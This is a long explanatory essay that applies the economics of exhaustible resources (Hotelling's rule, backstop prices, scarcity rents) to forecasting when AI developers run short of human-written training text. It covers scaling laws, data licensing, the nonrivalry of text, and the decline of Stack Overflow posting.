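# Forecasting when AI runs short of human data with the economics of exhaustible resources

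## What the data wall is and what resource economics offers

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people have written. Useful human text is limited, and developers have trained each generation of models on more of it. The *data wall* is the point at which a shortage of new human data would slow the progress of these models. Economists have studied a similar problem with oil, coal and metals for about a century. Their tools can help forecast the data wall if forecasters account for how text differs from oil.

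### Why better models have needed more text

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), so a novel of 100,000 words holds about 125,000 tokens. The count depends on the software that splits the text, but the common programs give similar totals, according to the full paper of the same name (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised).

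*Pretraining* is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the passage becomes slightly more probable. This is repeated across trillions of tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that large datasets are valuable because they contain more rare cases and fine distinctions for the model to learn.

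Researchers measure the result by the *loss*, a score for how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and tokens, and the formulas that describe the fall go by the name of *scaling laws*. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the training text grows. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experimental results. If a developer enlarges only the model, nearly all the remaining avoidable loss will eventually be in the data term.

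A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to divide it between model size and training data. An influential recommendation from 2020 was to use most of it on size, so that a developer with ten times the computing would build a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many large models of that period were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with the same amount of computing as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, though it was a quarter of the size.

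The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's proportions. Under this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens. The computing a training run needs is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with 100 times the computing should build a model ten times as large (10 billion parameters) and train it on ten times as much text (200 billion tokens). This is called *compute-optimal* training, and it means that developers need more text as they get more chips.

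The rule has held up as a description of the best use of a training budget, though the exact ratio of tokens to parameters varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found roughly equal growth of parameters and tokens, and that better text lowers the best ratio. But the rule no longer describes what developers do. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users gains by training a smaller model on more text than the rule prescribes, a practice known as *overtraining*. The performance of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models described in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) was still rising steadily at up to 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller one. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put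 the recent norm in August 2025 at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 400 tokens per parameter. The ratio varies widely between models, and Epoch AI's table of individual models lists one large model from June 2024 at 26 tokens per parameter and another from the same month at 96.

So overtraining makes the demand for text larger than the 20-token rule implies, at any given level of computing.

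### Gold, fossil fuel and "peak data"

The comparison with natural resources arrived in June 2024. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text, compared the search for text to a "literal gold rush". Besiroglu worried that developers who run short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and said that scaling had probably been the most important source of progress. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found it "kind of amazing" to be having "natural resource conversations" about things people write.

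The best-known version came six months later. On 13 December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for a 2014 paper. He told the audience that pretraining as the field knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing keeps growing while "we have but one internet" (Reuters, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). He also called data the "fossil fuel of AI" (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). The slogan came from the same talk, where he said "we have achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (PetaPixel, *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?*, 2025).

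"Peak data" echoes "peak oil", the idea that world oil production would reach a maximum and then decline. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* recounts how the phrase spread as far as Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The phrase was never very exact, and less than a year after the talk, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "at some point" pretraining "will run out of data", now describing the event as still to come.

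The concern has persisted after the slogan faded. In October 2026, 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The large-model race enters its second half"), cited the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that high-quality language data is finite and that a shortage may hold back future development.

### What economists would ask

Economists studying a resource that is running out first look at its *stock*, which is what has accumulated so far, and its *inflow*, which is what each year adds. For text the two are hard to compare. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, but that figure includes closed platforms and private messages. They settled on growth of between 0 and 10% a year for the part of the web that search engines index. Training sets had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates the inflow barely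 matters, and developers are drawing on the stock.

Geologists and economists also separate *resources* from *reserves*. The resource is everything in the ground. The reserve is the part that someone has located and could extract at a profit with present methods, so a higher price or a better drill can enlarge it without changing what is in the ground. The reserve of usable text can grow in a similar way. Researchers once considered books and scientific papers good training material and much of the web filler, until careful filtering produced web text that trained better models than the curated collections did. The reserve can also shrink when a website blocks the programs that collect its pages. 刘 and 段 (2026), in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* ("Of AI's three inputs, ordinary firms hold only one card"), point out that the data wall concerns the effective supply, the part that developers can obtain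 and lawfully use, and not the total amount of data in the world.

Harold Hotelling, whose 1931 article founded the economics of exhaustible resources, observed that as time passes, a resource runs down and its price rises, but people also learn more about how much of it there is. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) draws attention to this observation, which had been neglected. Any forecast that treats today's estimate of the stock as final ignores what people will learn about its size.

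Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to bring to market and sells for $70. The $30 is the *extraction cost*. For text, this is the cost of finding, copying, cleaning or commissioning it, excluding any fee to an owner. In most competitive markets, rival sellers would push the price down towards $30. But an oil owner can also leave the barrel in the ground and sell it next year, so they will sell today only at a price that makes up for losing that later sale. The $40 above cost is the *scarcity rent*. It is doubtful that text can earn a scarcity rent in the same sense, because text is *nonrival*, meaning that many developers can use the same page at once without leaving less for the others.

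Now suppose that somebody can make a synthetic fuel from coal, in practically unlimited quantities, for $100 a barrel. Economists call such a substitute a *backstop*. Buyers will switch before oil gets much more expensive than $100, so the scarcity rent can never rise far above $70. This is the most useful of these ideas for a forecaster, because a known backstop limits how bad a shortage can get, even when nobody knows the size of the stock. In AI, the candidate backstops are text written by models and trial-and-error training on scored tasks. Synthetic fuel replaces oil one for one, but neither of these replaces human text that way, which complicates the calculation.

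### Three questions under one name

Discussions of a data wall conflate three events. The first, called *full use* here, happens when the largest training set grows as large as the usable stock of human text. The second happens when the next useful token becomes expensive. The third is a slowdown in AI progress, which is the event most people care about.

It is easy to slide from one to another. In January 2025 Elon Musk declared that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year", as Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, reported. Models have improved a great deal since. Either Musk was wrong about full use, or full use did not bring a slowdown. (Pablo Villalobos, lead author of the Epoch AI estimate, was calmer at the time: nobody at the large AI companies seemed to be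 panicking, "or at least they don't email me if they are.")

Text can also become expensive long before developers have used all of it. In mid-2024, the largest disclosed training set held about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock of 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Yet AI companies were already signing deals to pay for text from Reddit and news publishers.

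To see how all the text could be used without a slowdown, suppose a developer trains on all 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 15 trillion parameters. The next year the developer has more computing power but no more text, so it puts all the extra computing into a larger model. How much better does the model get?

The loss formula can be used to estimate how much more computing a developer needs when the amount of text is fixed. If α and β are both one third, a round figure close to the published fits, half of the avoidable loss in a compute-optimal model comes from the limited size of the model and half from the limited amount of text. Training a model with eight times as many parameters on the same text takes eight times the computing. This cuts the model's share of the loss in half, because the cube root of eight is two, but leaves the text's share unchanged,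 so avoidable loss falls by 25%. When model and text grow together, avoidable loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computing, and the same 25% reduction takes 5.6 times the computing.

The table's time columns assume that computing grows fourfold a year, the rate O'Brien cites from the Epoch AI study.

| Extra computing, all spent on a larger model | Time to reach it | Ordinary scaling with the same gain | Time that would have taken |
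|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 18 months | 5.6 times | 15 months |
| 64 times | 3 years | 17 times | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years | 36 times | 2 years 7 months |
| unlimited | – | 64 times | 3 years |

In the first eighteen months after full use, the developer makes fifteen months' worth of progress. An additional improvement in training methods, equivalent to 1.4 times the computing over that period, would keep progress from slowing. Later the gap widens, and without new methods or data the gains stop. Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar result with a toy model, in which training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens yields gains equivalent to up to about 100 times the computing, followed by a plateau. The table ignores the higher cost of running larger models, and loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Still, an outside observer could easily miss the date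 of full use.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a slowdown is caused by a shortage of data. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relays a long-running Stanford study's conclusion that scaling is hitting limits. But chips, electricity and money can also limit scaling, and a shortage of text should have a distinct effect on what developers pay for text and its substitutes.

That is why the forecast needs prices as well as a count of tokens. Once the theory of resource prices is in place, it takes these steps:

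1. Decide in what sense human data can run out.
2. Estimate the stock and the date when training sets reach it.
3. Work out what each further source of human data costs.
4. Read licence fees and legal settlements for signs of scarcity.
5. Price synthetic data, the text that models write or rewrite, as a substitute.
6. Price reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error, as a substitute.
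7. Check the forecast against earlier predictions of exhaustion.
8. Combine the estimates into one forecast.

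## How scarcity rents and backstops set the price of a resource

The $40 scarcity rent on a $70 barrel of oil depends on what owners expect a barrel to sell for later. In a 1931 article, Hotelling worked out how the rent has to change from year to year. In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus added the backstop, which makes it possible to calculate how large the rent should be today.

### Selling now or selling later

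Start with a resource that costs nothing to extract. An owner can sell a unit today for $40, put the money in the bank at 10% interest and have $44 in a year. Or the owner can leave the unit in the ground and sell it next year. If owners expect next year's price to be $50, they will hold back, which raises today's price and leaves more to sell next year. If they expect $41, they will rush to sell and today's price will drop. The market settles only when next year's price is 10% above today's, because then owners gain nothing by switching from one plan to the other. The same argument applies to any pair of years, so the price grows at the rate of interest:

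p(t) = p(0)e^(rt)

Here p(t) is the price after t years, r is the interest rate, and e^(rt) is the growth factor when interest compounds continuously.

Suppose extraction costs a constant amount c per unit. The owner keeps only the rent, p − c, so the rent rather than the whole price has to grow at the rate of interest, which is *Hotelling's rule*. The $40 rent on the $70 barrel becomes $44 after a year and the price becomes $74, a rise of 5.7%. The price grows more slowly than the interest rate while extraction cost is a large part of it, and the two rates converge as rent makes up more of the price.

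Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, explains Hotelling's rule by treating the resource as an asset. A block of flats pays its owner an income, wears out, and may gain or lose value. Oil in the ground pays no income, so the owner's whole return has to come from its rising value. An asset that paid 4% of its value each year would need to gain only 6% a year in value to match a 10% interest rate.

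Hotelling's rule gives the growth of the rent but not its level, since rents of $4 and $400 can both grow at 10% a year. The size of the stock determines the level. If the price starts too low, buyers use up the resource too soon, and if it starts too high, some of the resource never sells. The market gets the price right only if somebody works this out decades ahead. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, doubted that many people do. Investors who plan to resell within a year care only about the next year's price rise, and even a price path with no rent will satisfy them for a while.

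### How a backstop fixes the level of the rent

Nordhaus's example of a backstop was the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. By his figures, the resources that were economical to recover at the time would power cars for perhaps 70 years, and electricity from breeder reactors would power them for about 100 million years.

Suppose the backstop costs b per unit, which caps the resource's price at b. An owner who still holds some of the resource when the price gets there gains nothing by waiting longer, and would have done better to sell earlier. If instead the resource ran out while its price was still below b, the price would jump to b overnight, and anyone who had kept a unit back would make far more than the bank pays. Owners who see this coming will hold some back. So the last unit sells just as the price reaches b. Call that date T. The rent on the last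 unit is b − c, and the rent at any earlier date is the same amount discounted at the rate of interest:

p(t) = c + (b − c)e^(−r(T−t))

If extraction costs $20, the backstop costs $100 and the switch to it is ten years away, the rent at the switch will be $80. At a 10% interest rate, continuous discounting over ten years divides that by 2.718, so the rent today is about $29 and the price is about $49. After five years the rent is about $49 and the price is about $69. After ten years the price reaches $100 and stays there.

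If engineers find a way to supply the backstop for $60, the final rent falls to $40 and today's rent to about $15, so today's price drops ten years before anyone uses the backstop. If the final rent stays at $80 but the interest rate is 20% instead of 10%, today's rent falls to $11 because the final rent is worth less today. At 10%, delaying the switch from ten years to twenty has the same effect. Nordhaus stressed how strongly the time to the switch affects today's rent. If extraction is free and today's rent is a tenth of the backstop's price, a change in supply or demand that doubles the time to the switch cuts the rent to a hundredth of that price.

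A higher interest rate doesn't always lower the rent, because it can also make the backstop more expensive. Nordhaus's reactors needed capital K for each unit of yearly output, and the yearly cost of that capital is (r + δ)K, where δ is the share that wears out each year. If extraction is free, the rent today is (r + δ)K e^(−rT), where T is the time until the switch to the backstop. Raising r increases the first factor and shrinks the last, so the rent falls only if T is longer than 1/(r + δ). (The printed article has this condition reversed.) With interest and wear both at 10%, a higher interest rate raises today's rent if the switch is less than five years away.

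The model determines T, which has been an assumption so far. In Nordhaus's simplest case, buyers want a fixed quantity D each year whatever the price, so a stock R lasts T = R/D years. In reality, buyers use less when the price is higher, so T and the price depend on each other and have to be solved for together. Suppose buyers would take 200 units a year at a price of zero and one unit less for every extra dollar. A stock of 1,294 units then lasts ten years on the price path above. The table gives the results of changing one assumption at a time.

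| Change | Rent today, demand fixed | Switch, demand fixed | Rent today, demand responds | Switch, demand responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29 | 10 years | $29 | 10 years |
| Backstop costs $60 | $15 | 10 years | $17 | 8.5 years |
| Interest rate of 20% | $11 | 10 years | $13 | 9 years |
| Stock twice as large | $11 | 20 years | $13 | 18 years |

A cheaper backstop lowers today's price, so buyers use more and the stock runs out a year and a half sooner. The earlier switch to the backstop keeps the rent from falling quite as far. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts only the date of exhaustion, because a cheaper substitute makes that date earlier.

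Scarcity also shows up late in the price. Nordhaus considered a resource whose rent is 5% of its price, with an interest rate of 10%. The price rises by 8% in the first decade, which hardly anyone would notice, then by 19%, 41%, 76% and 112% in successive decades. Users who extrapolate from the first decade will build the wrong equipment. Because the rent depends on expectations, it can also depart from the path in the formula. If sellers expect prices to rise faster than the interest rate, they hold back supply, which raises prices and seems to confirm the expectation.

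### Costs that rise, discoveries, and better drills

The constant cost c is the least realistic part of the model. Miners take the cheap deposits first and then move on to deeper or poorer ones. In 1976 Geoffrey Heal analysed a resource whose extraction cost rises with the total amount already extracted, until it reaches the cost of a backstop. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009), a review of the field, explains that extraction stops when the next unit would cost as much as the backstop. At that point the rent is zero, and some of the resource is still in the ground.

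The rent here comes instead from the fact that using a cheap unit today means turning to costlier ones sooner. It equals the present value of those extra costs. Suppose extraction cost rises steadily from $20 to $100 over ten years, by $8 a year, with the backstop at $100 and interest at 10%. The rent on the unit being sold is $51 at the start, $31 after five years and zero at the end, so the price goes from $71 to $91 to $100. The rent on each deposit still grows at the rate of interest until the deposit is used, as Hotelling's rule requires. But each new deposit costs more to extract than the last, so the rent on the unit being sold falls over time.

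In this example, the rent falls even as the resource nears the end of its use, so a forecaster who watched only the rent would wrongly conclude that scarcity was easing. The result depends on the shape of the cost curve. Livernois describes a long disagreement among theorists over whether the rent falls, rises or could do either, and under some standard assumptions about costs it never falls.

In Robert Pindyck's 1978 model, producers can also explore to add to their reserves. If they start with few reserves, exploration builds these up, which makes extraction cheaper and lowers the price. Later, new finds become rarer and costlier, producers run their reserves down, and the price climbs. The price therefore follows a U shape, even if everyone foresees all the discoveries. An unexpected discovery delays the switch to the backstop, so the rent drops at once and then grows again from the lower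 level.

In 1982 Margaret Slade derived the same U shape from improving technology. If better methods cut extraction cost by 5% a year while the rent grows at 10%, a resource that sells for $100, made up of $90 of cost and $10 of rent, gets cheaper for ten years. The price bottoms out at $82, by which time the rent has almost tripled to $27. By year twenty the price is back above $100, and the rent makes up over two-thirds of it. The price falls as long as the cost saving exceeds the growth in the rent, which at these rates means while cost is more than two-thirds of the price.

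Technology can offset much of the cost increase that depletion causes, though the size of the effect has to be measured. Livernois cites an estimate that the cost of finding natural gas in the United States would have risen by about 22% a year without new techniques, compared with an actual rise of 2.7% a year.

### How the rule has fared

If rents were a large part of resource prices, those prices should have risen over the long run. Gaudet examined US prices for seven metals and three fossil fuels, with most series starting between 1870 and 1900 and all ending in 2004. The average rate of change was not significantly different from zero for any of the ten. This result is weaker than it sounds because prices vary so much from year to year. If yearly changes typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, even 134 years of data can only estimate that average to within about 3.5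 percentage points either way. But a century of growth near the rate of interest would still have been clear in the data.

Slade's U-shaped price path fit the data better for a while, since many of the eleven price series in her 1982 article had turned upward in the 1970s. Later studies used more data and better statistics. According to Livernois, the most careful of them found more falling trends than rising ones up to 1990, with sudden jumps between trends and no common pattern.

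Prices test the rule only indirectly, because the rule concerns the rent. Researchers can rarely observe a rent, so they estimate the cost of extracting one more unit and subtract it from the price. Most of the results contradict the rule. One study in Livernois's review used monthly records from an underground mine between 1975 and 1981 to estimate the interest rate at which the rent grew, and repeatedly got negative rates. Data from fourteen Canadian copper mines also failed to fit the rule. In 1997, Slade and Henry Thille reanalyzed the copper data and adjusted the rule for the risk of holding a mine when prices are volatile. Their test did not reject the adjusted rule, but they warned that it had very little power to do so.

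In the mid-twentieth century, a single Canadian company, INCO, dominated the world's nickel supply, and the price of nickel was far above its cost. Economists who separated the effects of scarcity and market power found that most of this gap came from INCO's market power. The scarcity rent was no more than about 5% of the metal's value. Canada's known reserves were then about 70 times yearly extraction, and the backstop formula also gives a tiny rent when the switch date is that remote.

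The best support for Hotelling's rule comes from the old-growth forests of the US Pacific Northwest, which are several hundred years old and so effectively nonrenewable. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bid is a fair measure of the rent, without any need to estimate costs. Livernois and two colleagues found that these bids were consistent with rents growing at an interest rate of 8.6%, which is plausible. Livernois suggests it also helped that everybody knew how much old forest was left. Mining companies keep revising their estimates of what is underground, and the rent changes with each revision.

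Laboratory markets support that explanation. Templeton and Wood (2023), in *Tests with Lab Experiments of Hotelling's Rule about Prices of Non-Renewable Resources*, had students sell an imaginary resource in groups of four over four rounds, with a virtual bank paying interest on their earnings. The students knew the stock, the demand and the interest rate exactly. When the stock was scarce, average prices rose from round to round, and they started lower and ended higher when the interest rate was higher, as the theory predicts. When the stock was ample, prices mostly stayed flat. Many individual sellers strayed a long way from the best strategy, but average prices still followed the theory. People therefore do seem to choose between selling now and selling later as the theory predicts when they know what they own, though real owners seldom know this.

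Hart and Spiro (2011) combined earlier studies with their own simple calculations for oil and coal in *The elephant in Hotelling's room*. They concluded that scarcity rents had historically been marginal or non-existent, and almost certainly did not dominate prices when they wrote.

#### Five centuries of British coal

*The allocation of energy resources in the very long run* (Fouquet, 2015) is the most direct check on the backstop formula. It tests Nordhaus's model on more than five hundred years of British energy prices. Coal was the exhaustible resource, and the backstop was wood and charcoal, which Britain could have imported in very large amounts because Sweden was nine times the size of England and Russia 340 times. Fouquet used the pithead price to approximate extraction cost and treated the difference between it and the local selling price as the rent.

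From 1500 to 1800, coal sold near the mines of north-east England for about 40 per tonne of oil equivalent in constant money. Extraction cost 20 to 30 per tonne from 1600, when the cost figures begin, leaving a rent of a quarter to a half of the price. Miners kept digging deeper over those centuries, but better techniques kept the cost roughly level.

People then began to fear that coal would run out. In 1861 a geologist estimated that recoverable coal would last 1,100 years at the current rate of use. By 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons, who allowed for growing consumption, had cut the estimate to about 80 years. The rent rose from around 40% of the pre-tax price in 1857 to 70% in 1872, and peaked at 75% in the mid-1880s. Fouquet acknowledges that the rise may have coincided with these fears by chance.

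The formula predicts the right direction but not the right size. At a real interest rate of 4%, about the level in 1880, a switch 80 years away should produce a rent equal to only 4% of the gap between the costs of charcoal and of mining coal. For the rent to reach 70% of the price, charcoal would have had to cost more than seventeen times as much as coal. Charcoal had cost three times as much in the seventeenth century and less than one and a half times as much by 1800. Most of that rent must have come from something other than a distant switch date, perhaps a shortage of working mines during a boom, or fear.

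Rents were linked no more firmly to interest rates. In the late eighteenth century real rates fell from 4% to zero and rents jumped, as the formula requires. Through much of the nineteenth century the two were barely related, and after 1880 they fell together. Fouquet's impression is that energy markets ignore the finiteness of a resource until there is a crisis, and then perhaps overreact. The overreaction led to new coalfields, more efficient engines and eventually new fuels. Britain replaced coal with oil, gas and electricity rather than charcoal, the backstop that a forecaster in 1865 would have put into the formula.

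#### Did Hotelling mean it for minerals?

One reply is that economists have been testing the wrong rule. Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer (2020), in *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics*, studied Hotelling's unpublished papers and concluded that the bare rule was never valid for mineral resources. Hotelling had devised it by 1924 for abstract assets, according to *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool* (2020), a statement from CNRS, the French research organisation where Missemer works. Over the next six years, partly through letters to oil engineers, he identified two geological complications: costs rise as extraction proceeds, and increasing production quickly is expensive. With both included, output can rise and then fall while the price falls and then rises. After the 1973 oil crisis, Robert Solow gave the name "Hotelling rule" to what was only the first equation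 of Hotelling's 1931 article.

Hotelling's rule can be reconciled with past prices, but it is of little use for predicting the next ten years of them, because a model that includes rising costs, technology and surprise discoveries can produce almost any price path. Livernois simulated a hundred periods of prices in a model where the rule holds by construction. After he added falling costs, four unexpected discoveries and random noise, the first fifty or sixty periods looked nothing like the textbook curve. He concludes that nothing in the price record is inconsistent with the rule, but also that the rule has not been a significant influence on prices.

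### What a forecaster can still use

The price ceiling set by the backstop is the most reliable part of the theory. It holds even if owners lack foresight, as long as buyers won't pay $120 for something they can replace for $100. But the cost of the backstop is hard to predict. Fouquet notes that breeder reactors, the expected backstop in 1973, still looked very expensive forty years later, while British coal was replaced by a substitute whose cost nobody had estimated. A forecaster should therefore consider several possible substitutes, each with a range of costs, and update them as often as the estimate of the stock.

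The cost curve is also useful because, in Heal's version of the theory, the resource stops mattering when the next unit costs as much as the substitute, however much remains in the ground. Forecasters can therefore compare two costs, both of which they can try to measure, instead of asking when the resource will run out. This also works when owners are short-sighted, because miners start with the cheapest deposits they know of whether or not they have considered the distant future.

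The rent formula is best used backwards, as a check on other people's explanations. Given a rent, a backstop cost and an interest rate, it can be solved for the switch date the market seems to expect:

T = ln((b − c)/rent)/r

In the earlier example, a rent of $29 implies a switch in ten years. If half of that rent comes from market power, as with INCO's nickel, the switch is seventeen years away. If instead the backstop will cost $60 rather than $100, the switch is only three years away. The formula is too sensitive to these inputs to forecast the date, but it can expose a bad argument. With these numbers, it gives a rent of about 50 cents for a shortage fifty years away, so anyone who blames a $29 gap between price and cost on such a shortage has to explain the difference.

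Even this use assumes that there is an owner who gains by holding the resource back, which for human text is far from obvious.

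## Decide in what sense human data can run out

Burning oil uses it up, but training a model on a novel leaves the novel available for the next developer to train on. This difference is the strongest objection to forecasting the data wall with resource economics, and it completely defeats one part of the theory.

### Where the argument for Hotelling's rule breaks

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the observation that data is "infinitely usable". Hotelling's rule applies when an owner can sell each unit only once. The oil owner who expected $50 next year held back, because $40 today would grow to only $44. The owner of a text archive can take the $40, bank it, and sell the same archive again next year for $50, which makes $94, compared with $50 from waiting. A higher expected price doesn't change the comparison, because the owner collects next year's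 price either way. The scarcity rent compensated the oil owner for losing a later sale, and since the archive owner loses no sale, nothing makes the price rise at the rate of interest.

Economists call this "dynamic nonrivalry". In the model of *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), firms can use and trade data again in later periods, but the data loses some of its value each period, which is another reason to sell early.

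Some owners do hold data back. Jones and Tonetti argue that a firm may hoard data because it fears a buyer will use the data to displace it. This motive depends on who the buyer is and would be just as strong if the world's supply of text were unlimited.

The buyers' side of the theory still applies to data, so the backstop's price ceiling and the cost curve do too, but the rent formula does not.

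*Data as the New Oil* (Farronato, 2025) compares the two resources more broadly. Both need technology to make them valuable. Edwin Drake's 1859 oil well in Pennsylvania soon shut down because crude oil, then useful mostly in lamps, was too cheap to justify running it, and it took decades of advances in refining to make oil more valuable. Data differs from oil in that it is nonrival, buyers can't judge it before they have it, and people keep producing more of it, increasingly with the help of models trained on earlier data. Farronato also distinguishes data that stays useful, such as a date of birth, from data that goes stale, such as a person's recent searches. The lasting kind is closer to oil, and by the same test a Victorian novel is more like oil than a guide to last year's software is.

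Several things connected with text can still run out, and they behave so differently that a single exhaustion date would be misleading.

### Text that is new to a model

A model learns the most from a page the first time it trains on it, and less from each further pass. For any one model, the text it hasn't trained on is therefore a *fixed stock*. But training one model doesn't use up the text for another. Ten refineries that each process 15 million barrels of oil use up 150 million barrels, while ten developers that each train on the same 15 trillion tokens use only 15 trillion between them. If one of those developers later trains a new model from scratch, all 15 trillion tokens are new to that model.

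The stock of text therefore limits how large a training set can get. To forecast when the stock will be fully used, a forecaster needs to know the size of the largest single training set but not the number of developers, since they can all train on the same text. An oil forecast that ignored the number of buyers would be badly wrong, because each buyer uses up some of the oil.

### Access that competitors don't have

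An owner of text can sell exclusive access only once, but this may not bring back Hotelling's choice between selling now and selling later, because the owner has a reason to resell the text afterward. Suppose a developer would pay $10 million for an archive that no competitor will ever have, but only $2 million for one that all of them can buy. After collecting the $10 million, the seller would gain by selling more copies at $2 million each, since copying costs almost nothing. The first buyer can expect this, so it offers something closer to $2 million.

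*Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) treats data as a *durable good*, one that stays useful after it is sold. The seller of a durable good competes with its own future sales, a problem the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. The problem is worse for data, because each extra copy sold also lowers the value of the copies already sold. A contract that forbids further sales is hard to enforce, because the seller can rename the dataset or add a little noise and sell what is effectively the same thing.

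Subscriptions recover much of the lost revenue. On Datarade, an online data marketplace, Liu and colleagues found that over 80% of more than 3,000 products came with a subscription option and 64% with a one-time price (many had both). They infer from how sellers charge, not from prices or profits, that at least half of the sellers have significant power to extract rents. This conclusion may not apply to training text, because a model keeps what it has learned when a subscription lapses. A text owner would have to license each new model separately to be paid again.

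The value of exclusivity also depends on whether the seller competes with the buyer. *Data as Commodity* (2025) prices data by weighing the seller's loss of exclusivity against the buyer's gain in accuracy, and finds cases where a seller can benefit even from giving data away. A newspaper is unlikely to benefit this way if its readers might ask a chatbot instead.

In *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make data rival by technical means. They generate a small synthetic dataset that fits one chosen model so closely that other models get little from it. On one test dataset, this made the other models' performance over 80% worse. The method was designed for data such as customer records, which are very different from trillions of tokens of prose. The owner also keeps the original data and could presumably make another version for the next buyer.

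### New writing

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the best-documented case of people ceasing to write. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the peak month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). These counts exclude deleted posts, so the real fall is probably a little steeper.

The decline began long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and users had already complained for years about hostile moderation. They asked 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, a decline of about 8% a year. At that rate, they would have asked just over a million in 2025, but they asked only 109,000.

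*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) isolates ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, and by 15% on average over the period. Experts reduced their posting about as much as beginners did.

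Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) doubt such estimates in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, because comparing Stack Overflow with other websites also picks up anything else that changed at Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts asking for advice rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched on each of 66 earlier dates and found "effects" as large as the published ones, which can only have come from communities that were already on different trends. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when chatbots were weaker and less common. The objection weakens the 25% figure, but Stack Overflow's earlier trend can't explain why the site received only a tenth of the questions that trend implied.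 The objection also means that nobody should apply Stack Overflow's decline to the whole web.

Easy questions disappeared first. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of these before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of posts, where a model needs new text least. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports a similar shift in a study of 9.3 million questions up to 2023, in which questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

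Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but they measure advanced questions as a share of a shrinking total. If their shares hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, a drop of nearly 90%.

The supply of answers also changed. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, users who had mostly answered questions answered fewer, while those who had mostly asked them answered more. Other users accepted a smaller share of the askers' answers, which also came to resemble ChatGPT's.

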